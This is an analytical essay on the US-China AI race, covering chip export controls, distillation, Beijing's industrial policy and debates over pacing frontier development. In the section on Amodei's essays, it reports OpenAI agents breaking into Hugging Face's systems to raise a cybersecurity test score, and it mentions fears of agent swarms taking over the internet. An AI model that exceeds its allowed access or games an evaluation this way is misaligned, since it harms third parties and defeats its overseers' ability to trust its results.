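On 26 November, Reuters reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 had been delayed and that Moonshot feared its release cycle would double. According to the same report, carried by The Business Times, Moonshot does not think computing capacity inside China could replace what it rents abroad. Moonshot had reportedly already dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries. Hindustan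 Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reported that bankers were reconsidering a loan for chips that a Singapore company planned to rent to ByteDance.

The rule has affected companies that build products on existing models much less. The founder of an education company told AFP that few such businesses train their own models, and those that do can manage without the best chips (The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*). If Beijing cares most about spreading AI through the economy, the rule harms its plans less than it harms Moonshot's.

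The effects of the chip rule are also hard to separate from those of American defences against distillation. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the defences should soon slow updates to existing models, because updates rely on post-training, the stage that refines a model's skills. Scarce chips should mainly delay flagship models, which need a large new pretraining run to build their basic abilities.

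Zhipu's releases only partly fit this. The defences reportedly helped to delay the flagship, but Zhipu still released GLM-5.3 on 17 November and GLM-5.4 six days later, both built on existing base models. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* attributes GLM-5.3's gains mainly to post-training. Moonshot has reportedly begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead.

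The rule's eventual effect depends mostly on enforcement. ChinaTalk calculates that, by the end of 2028, blocking each tenth of China's rented compute would set back its supply of compute for frontier training by a little over a month. The six months in the article's title therefore correspond to blocking roughly half. One exemption covers compute used only for commercial recommendation systems, which choose what a user sees next. The largest data centre operator in Johor, the Malaysian state where most of this renting happens, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company that is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If officials interpret the exemption broadly, much of that compute could stay available.

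### Beijing's industrial policy before and after 2022

China's government wanted its own chip industry long before the US export controls of October 2022. In 2014, the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines for developing the industry, and the government set up a national chip fund. The State Council's 2017 AI plan aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The US had also restricted some Chinese companies before 2022, so Chinese policies from those years may already have been reactions to American pressure.

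| Date | Chinese measure | Main US restrictions at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | First chip fund, about 139 billion yuan | Older controls, mainly on military uses |
| 2017 | National AI plan | The same |
| 2019 | Second chip fund, about 204 billion yuan | Huawei blacklisted, the most advanced chipmaking machines withheld |
| 2024 | Third chip fund, 344 billion yuan | Advanced AI chips and more chipmaking equipment |
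| 2025 | AI start-up fund, AI Plus plan, limits on H20 imports | The same, plus high-bandwidth memory |
| 2026 | H200 imports mostly blocked, data centre plan | H200 sales allowed, renting restricted |

The third chip fund is larger than the first two combined, which suggests that the controls made Beijing spend more on a goal it already had. But the funds were growing before 2022 too, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway.

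AI Plus looks less like a response to the controls. The State Council's 2025 document sets targets for how widely people and businesses use AI, and follows the pattern of the 2015 "Internet Plus" programme. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes related measures, including an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups and a national network to pool computing resources. RAND thinks these policies help, but attributes most of the industry's growth to private companies and criticises the wasteful allocation of scarce AI chips.

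The clearest change since 2022 is the pressure on Chinese companies to buy domestic AI chips. Beijing has ordered technology companies to find alternatives to Nvidia, and plans to spend 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years, with at least 80 percent of the technology coming from local suppliers. In a Bloomberg Intelligence survey in June 2026, Chinese executives expected to spend 46 percent of their AI chip budgets on domestic products over the next year, up from 30 percent.

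Beijing has also kept out chips that Washington was willing to sell. It restricted imports of the H20 after the US allowed sales again in 2025, and of the H200 in 2026. American officials said in July that the number of Nvidia chips reaching China since the approval was "trivial". The 890,000 H200s that Chinese companies could have bought equal almost a fifth of IFP's estimate of China's total supply, and would have added about as much compute as smugglers have brought in.

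The block is incomplete. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* says that Chinese authorities often ignore grey-market imports and made official exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Many H200s are reportedly in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let them into the mainland if the shortage gets worse.

American arguments for selling chips to China, such as Lutnick's hope of keeping Chinese developers dependent, may have encouraged Beijing's refusal to buy them. The Morningstar analyst Phelix Lee told Bloomberg that Jensen Huang's case for sales alerted Beijing to the danger of relying on foreign chips. If so, the prediction that sales would make China dependent was self-defeating, because it helped persuade Beijing not to buy.

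### What economists can measure

The effect of export controls on American suppliers is easier to measure than their effect on Chinese AI. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues studied American companies whose Chinese customers came under controls. These suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover. Their share prices fell relative to the market, a combined loss of about $130 billion. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also declined, and the researchers found no sign that the companies moved their supply chains back to the US or to friendly countries.

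Those losses affect the gap if they leave American companies with less money for research. That is plausible for a supplier that cannot replace its Chinese customers, but less so for Nvidia in 2026. 80,000 Hours points out that American cloud companies cannot get enough chips, so another buyer usually takes the chips that are not sold to China.

A similar study of Chinese innovation could compare the patents of blacklisted companies with those of comparable companies that the US did not blacklist. But the blacklist also affects the second group, which may stockpile foreign parts, receive new subsidies or win orders from the blacklisted companies. Patents are also a poor measure of AI capability. And the controls on AI chips apply to every Chinese developer, so researchers have no unrestricted Chinese lab to compare with the restricted ones.

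### Why the measured gap does not settle it

China's lag on Epoch AI's index has not grown steadily since the first export controls. Critics can take this as proof that the controls failed, but the gap might have closed altogether without them.

Chip controls also take years to affect models. DeepSeek trained the models that shocked Washington in early 2025 mostly on H800 and H20 chips, according to the Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem*. Nvidia sold the H800 legally for nearly seven months before the US blocked it. The Institute for Progress also notes that labs used past generations of chips for frontier training for about four years. DeepSeek's success is therefore weak evidence of how a Chinese lab would do without American chips.

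Tencent's experience shows how long the delay can be. In November 2023, a month after Washington closed the H800 loophole, Martin Lau said Tencent had enough chips to keep developing its AI model and would look for a domestic source of training chips (South China Morning Post, *Tencent can shoulder latest US tech export restrictions*). Three years later, he told investors that a new rule would slow training, and he still described relying on domestic chips as a longer-term prospect.

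A lack of money may also explain China's shortage of compute. Chan testified to Congress that both compute and capital constrain Chinese developers, and the Bank of Finland's BOFIT *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026) attributes their focus on efficient models to both export limits and tighter financing. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu and the start-up MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI. Those start-ups could not have matched American companies even if Nvidia had been free to sell them any of its chips.

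For the large companies, however, the controls seem to be the tighter limit. Tencent invested more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in South-East Asia, about as much compute as China's entire rented supply, and BIS returned the applications without a decision.

The controls may also have changed Chinese companies' strategy. These companies release open models at low prices and emphasise wide adoption over having the best model. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) calls it "an open question" whether they chose this approach or adapted to necessity. If they would have chosen it anyway, some of the gap at the frontier is not due to limited access to chips.

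Distillation also makes the effect of a chip shortage harder to see. If distillation improved as the controls became more effective, the gap could stay at seven months.

### Until 2028, and after

The case that the controls have widened the gap is strongest for the years up to about 2028. Anthropic, which has an interest in the question, says that compute is what limits Chinese labs, and the labs' behaviour supports this. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because that was easier than training their model at home. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

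The size of the effect is a guess, because it depends on how much more compute Chinese labs could have bought without the controls. At the rate of progress IFP uses, each doubling of their compute would have narrowed the gap by about three months. Wu expects 2027 and 2028 to be the tightest years, which suggests that the effect has not yet peaked.

*China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an August 2025 opinion article in the Hindustan Times, argued that the controls had pushed China into building its own chips and had already failed. Its main example was a Zhipu model that needed only eight Nvidia H20s to run. Those are American chips, and running a model takes far less compute than training one, so the example does not show that China could do without Nvidia.

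Better evidence has appeared since. Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors roughly doubled in two years, to a fifth in 2025. Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei's. Epoch AI describes how using Chinese chips could lead to more use. Developers who must use Huawei's chips find faults in its software, Huawei fixes them, and the chips become easier for the next developer to use. Without the controls, most of these developers would have stayed with Nvidia, and Huawei would have learned more slowly.

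China could stop relying on American chips around 2028 and still remain well behind in compute until the 2030s. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, China expands its production of high-bandwidth memory 18-fold by the end of 2030. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents that year, about three or four times China's entire present supply by IFP's count. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

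How soon that changes depends on two sets of American export controls that work against each other. The ban on selling AI chips gives Huawei customers, while the bans on selling chipmaking machines and memory limit how many chips it can make for them. If the bans on machines and memory hold, Huawei will have more orders than it can fill, but if they fail, the chip ban will have helped to fund Nvidia's strongest competitor. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that the controls can at best slow and disrupt China's efforts.

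DeepSeek's V5 should provide the next piece of evidence. If it is close to the frontier and was trained mainly on Huawei's chips, that would show the chips can handle the largest training runs, but not that Huawei can make enough of them for Moonshot, Zhipu and everyone else who has been renting computing power from Malaysia.

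## Race rhetoric, US industrial policy and the case for slowing down

Export controls are meant to slow China down, but a government can also protect a lead by speeding up its own companies. The Trump administration has cited the race with China as a reason to build data centres and power plants quickly and to regulate AI lightly. In autumn 2026, the lead also became part of the case for caution when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that American companies must slow down, but not by more than their lead over China.

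### The 2025 action plan

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), published on 23 July, opens by declaring that the US is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and must win it, as it won the space race. It does not estimate how many months ahead the US is. It describes the US as the world leader in data centre construction, chip performance and models. It says the US is behind in energy, because China has rapidly expanded its electricity grid while American capacity has stagnated since the 1970s, and in collecting scientific data, where other countries, "including our adversaries", have raced ahead.

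The plan omits an estimate of the lead, although David Sacks, one of three officials who signed its introduction, had put it at three to six months in June. The White House may have left it out because the race in the plan is not mainly about models. It wrote that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards. A country with the best models could still lose foreign customers to cheaper ones. The researcher Lennart Heim told Ostrovsky that different people see the race as spreading AI through the economy, building robots or creating human-like general intelligence. A benchmark gap in months is a poor measure of progress in robotics or adoption.

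| Area | Main measures | Stated link to the race |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Fewer environmental reviews, faster permits, federal land for construction | The US cannot build fast enough under present rules |
| Energy | Keep existing power plants open, connect new nuclear and geothermal plants faster | China has expanded its grid |
| Regulation | Steer federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" AI rules, review past consumer-protection cases | Red tape would cost the US its leadership |
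| Exports | Sell complete AI systems to allies, close gaps in chipmaking controls | Allies would otherwise turn to rivals |

The comparison with China is most relevant to energy. Chris Miller told Ostrovsky that energy is the AI input in which the US is least competitive, and China's grid shows how fast a country can build. But American companies are short of power because they have so many chips to run, and they would need more electricity even if China had no AI industry.

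The timing of the deregulation also suggests that the gap did not cause it. Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, but the model did not alarm Washington until a week later, when it convinced many officials that China was close.

In one passage, the White House argued that the government should test American models because the US is ahead, so the dangers in those models are probably a preview of what adversaries will soon have. It also told CAISI to compare American and adversary systems and assess "the state of international AI competition". CAISI's 2026 gap estimates are assessments of this kind, and they came after the government had committed to winning.

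### Falling behind as a reason not to regulate

American technology companies had warned about China for years before anyone published regular measurements of the gap. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the fear of losing to China back to the country's 2017 national AI plan. Testifying to the Senate in 2018 after a scandal over users' data, Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. The investor Marc Andreessen later argued, in an essay against AI safety regulation, that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese "global dominance". The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War".

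Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to anything gets it done. This insider's impression is hard to test. Transformer notes that the Defense Department's request for AI funding grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. But ChatGPT came out in the same period, so the department might have wanted more money even without concern about China.

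More recently, opponents of regulation have cited estimates of the US lead. David Sacks, for example, argued that a lead of six to nine months made every month count. In spring 2026, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief put the gap at only two to three months, about half of what Epoch AI's scores show for late April. The article argued that Washington should stop trying to win a race to the frontier, because the economic advantage goes to whoever spreads AI through the economy first. A short lead supports Sacks's conclusion only if reaching the frontier first gives a country a lasting advantage.

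### Amodei's two essays

By late July 2026, some of the pressure to slow down was coming from inside the American companies. OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training. OpenAI researchers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", and Altman said that companies might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

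Amodei took up the petition's phrase on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and he feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

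Without that agreement, the democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. But Amodei also wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. The lead on Epoch AI's index has averaged about six months in 2026, so under Amodei's rule the democracies could not slow down by a full year.

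He therefore wants to make the lead longer. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei asked Washington in the essay to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. Anthropic had forecast in May that measures like these, together with action against distillation, could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. A lead that long would cover the extra year or two. But the forecast was for 2028, and the swarm that Amodei fears could arrive in 2027, so most of the extra lead may come too late even if the forecast is right.

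In a second essay on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He proposes laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside companies. He also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve its future models. Anthropic would try a 14-day version of the wait and delay one pretraining run by six weeks.

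*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much time these steps would gain, using a model of how AI speeds up its own development from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works. In that model, the 60-to-90-day wait delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait delays the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

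These delays are medians of very uncertain estimates, which assume that the waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A lead of six or seven months is longer than any of them, so the US could adopt any of the waiting periods Amodei has proposed without breaking his rule. The longest would use up most of the lead if China did not slow down.

### Reactions in Washington and Beijing

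Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the September essay, but Trump dismissed it within a day. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* quotes him as saying that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers. He said the US was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. Amodei treats the lead as time that the US can use for safety. Trump's remark implies that the US must keep all of its lead, which would rule out even a short slowdown.

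His administration did adopt some safety measures soon afterwards. According to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), Trump announced a voluntary accord with the heads of six large American technology companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: controls within each company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. Companies could do all of this without slowing AI development, so the accord fits Trump's view of the race.

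Chinese state media saw the essay as an attack. Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), and China's commerce ministry also criticised it. China Daily compared the proposed coordination to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The paper thought Amodei and his supporters wanted to slow China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

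These outlets would probably have attacked any call for tighter chip controls, but Xiang Ligang, an observer quoted by Global Times, identified a real difficulty. In Asianet Newsable's *China slams Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI as 'hostile' & 'groundless'*, he points out that Amodei accepts that pacing AI development requires China's cooperation, yet asks for restrictions that would widen the American lead. China would have to agree to slow down with a country that was trying to keep it behind.

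Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* predicts the opposite, that Beijing is more likely to cooperate if the US is comfortably ahead. There is little evidence for either view. The summit between Trump and Xi Jinping later in September produced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, so the hostile editorials did not prevent modest cooperation. About a week later, The Star reported, it was Trump who rejected calls to work with China on AI safety.

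### Many years instead of months

The AI Futures Project shares Amodei's worry about speed but thinks no plausible lead is long enough. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. The US lead is far shorter than that, so an agreement with China is probably necessary.

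The group therefore wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show Beijing that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If the talks fail and China seems determined to build superintelligence, the group thinks the US should resume research as slowly as it can without losing. This fallback is close to Amodei's rule. He and Lifland disagree about how long safety work will take and whether to pause before an agreement.

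If Lifland is right, whether China is six or 12 months behind matters little for safety, because both are far shorter than the time needed. But if a year or two would help greatly, as Amodei says, those extra six months could determine how much of the safety work gets done.

On Lifland's view, a shorter slowdown could still be worthwhile. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* weighs the fear of ceding ground to authoritarian states and concludes that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference. Lifland also calls Amodei's waiting period a good first step. The difficulty is political, because a president who will not give up any of a six-month lead is unlikely to begin a pause of unknown length in the hope that Beijing will join.

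### If Chinese developers slowed down too

Amodei's rule assumes that China keeps its pace when the US slows down. ChinaTalk questioned this in December because Chinese developers gain so much from following American ones. How much a US slowdown would slow them depends on how far their progress relies on new American models.

Suppose the US is seven months ahead and its companies make no progress at the frontier for six months. If Chinese developers do not depend on American releases, they keep progressing at the same pace and the gap shrinks to one month. A halt of more than seven months would put China ahead, as Amodei's rule predicts.

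Suppose instead that Chinese developers would be 14 months behind on their own, the upper end of ChinaTalk's estimate, and that following the Americans halves this to seven. After a six-month US halt, they would be eight months behind on their own. If following still halves the distance, the gap would be four months. Under these assumptions, the US could halt for 14 months in total before losing its lead.

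A company can also finish its models on time and hold them back for testing. ChinaTalk expects that if American companies kept developing at full speed but delayed every release by six months, they would keep their real lead or even widen it, because Chinese developers would have only older models to learn from. The table includes this case but, for simplicity, leaves out the time companies already hold models back.

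| | China does not depend on US releases | Following the US halves China's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at the start | 7 months | 7 months |
| Gap after a six-month halt in US progress | 1 month | 4 months |
| Gap to released US models, if companies hold each back for six months | 1 month | 4 months |
| Gap to unreleased US models in that case | 7 months | 10 months |
| Length of halt that would use up the lead | 7 months | 14 months |

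Holding models back could therefore make the US look weaker on public benchmarks while its real lead grew from seven months to ten. But it would not slow the development of dangerous capabilities inside the companies, Amodei's main worry, so ChinaTalk does not count it as pacing.

The halved lag assumes that the loss of new American models would affect Chinese developers at once, which may be wrong. A developer that is seven months behind can still learn a lot from American models that are already available. In the extreme case, Chinese companies would only reproduce each American model seven months after its release. They would keep releasing better models during a six-month halt, and the gap would fall to one month even though they depended on the US completely. They would then run out of models to reproduce, and seven months after the Americans resumed, the gap would be back at seven months.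 The measured gap would therefore be smallest around the end of the halt, and officials who did not expect it to widen again might abandon the policy just before it did.

American companies could also slow down by using less compute. At the rate of progress implied by the Institute for Progress's figures, halving their compute would shorten their lead by a little over three months. ChinaTalk concludes that such restrictions would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it, which strengthens the case for American regulation without an agreement with China.

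New defences against distillation would change these estimates. OpenAI reported that testers' success rate at recovering its models' hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. If such defences stopped Chinese developers from gaining anything by following, China would fall to 14 months behind, and a six-month American halt would reduce the gap to eight. The US would have more room to slow down, although China would no longer slow down with it. Complete success is unlikely, because when an American model writes software on a customer's computer, the customer can still see which files it edits and which tests it runs. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers have copied most in coding.

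80,000 Hours expects a Chinese equivalent of Claude Mythos within months. A US slowdown would do little to prevent that, because Mythos already exists. A slowdown could delay only the dangers of models not yet built.

### Why no lead may feel large enough

Better calculations would not help if people in Washington don't believe the US lead is real. Qian lists six common reasons for thinking that China is catching up or winning, whatever the benchmarks show. Three concern inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data), and three concern its use (commercial products, open-weight models and adoption across the economy). Qian argues that people who hold these beliefs mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for capabilities and single examples for the whole picture.

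People mistake China's electricity supply for AI capability. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and spare power cannot replace missing chips. China's advantage in data is also smaller than it looks. Only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese, and recent AI gains have come increasingly from specialised training data, which Chinese companies still buy from others.

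Qian's evidence on talent is less reassuring. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025, but these were people who had already settled in the US, not recent graduates. Ostrovsky reports that the share of top researchers working in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2022. Still, Qian is probably right that where researchers work changes too slowly to matter during a slowdown of several months.

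Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible" so that democracies have "breathing room" to slow down. Qian warns that if nobody says when the lead would be large enough, "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating speed, because each new gain would be something else to protect.

Estimates of the US–China AI gap can reassure people, as they did in Washington before the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3. But policymakers did not slow AI development while they felt reassured, and that single release shook their confidence.

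Officials could make the question easier by asking how large a lead a specific measure needs. They could then say in advance what the lead is for and what size would be enough. On Lifland's figures, a 60-to-90-day waiting period needs a lead of up to five months, which the US already has on most estimates. Officials would still have to decide how much risk to take with the remaining month or two, and this approach would not persuade someone who worries more about China's manufacturing than its AI models.

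### Whether China is racing

Some critics think the debate starts from a mistaken picture of China. Transformer argues that the race story may rest on misconceptions about Beijing's priorities. Chan told Congress that those priorities centre on using AI in industry and public services. The Cipher Brief describes a competitive industry rather than a national project, with companies pursuing quite different businesses. Zhipu earns more than 60 percent of its revenue from installing AI for companies, while MiniMax earns about 70 percent from selling access to its models abroad.

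Chinese officials also worry about AI, though not always for Amodei's reasons. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes an article by the state security minister, Chen Yixin, who warned of cyberattacks and data leaks but also of threats to China's political and ideological security. Tom's Hardware reports that the country's standards authority has said AI needs monitoring because it may go beyond human control. China's leaders want to control such risks, but they also want to accelerate AI development and depend less on foreign technology, so they may have no intention of slowing down even if they are not racing to build superintelligence.

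Some people inside China's AI companies feel that they are racing. In September 2026, a blog post by the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu spread widely. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates Liu's explanation for continuing with work that will probably make Liu's own skills obsolete. Liu wrote that other companies would build the same systems anyway if Liu stopped, so there was "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Liu also did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. One post doesn't show what Chinese researchers generally think. But Liu's reasoning resembles that of Americans who say they cannot slow down because China won't, and the prospect of a lasting American lead gave Liu a reason to keep working.

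People who accept that Beijing is not racing today can still argue that the US should prepare for a rival, because plans change faster than capabilities. Noahpinion cites cyberattacks as the reason to prepare. Nuclear weapons deter both sides because each could destroy the other. But a country with much better AI might be able to break into its rival's banks and block any attack in return, so a large and lasting lead for either side could upset the balance of power.

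Critics reply that a government can be authoritarian at home without threatening other countries, as *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues. That is true, but it does not show that China is harmless, and few governments would rely on this argument for their security. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what exactly the US needs to stay ahead in. A lead in cyberattack matters if the other side cannot defend itself, while a slightly higher score on a general index may not matter at all. Drones require factories, minerals and trained crews as well as AI.

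Caution is therefore a better reason to keep up in particular military and cyber capabilities than to seek the largest possible lead in everything. A cautious policy also has to account for the danger of being too far ahead. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level general AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Amodei sees a lead as breathing room, but Chinese leaders could see it as a sign that they are running out of time to act.
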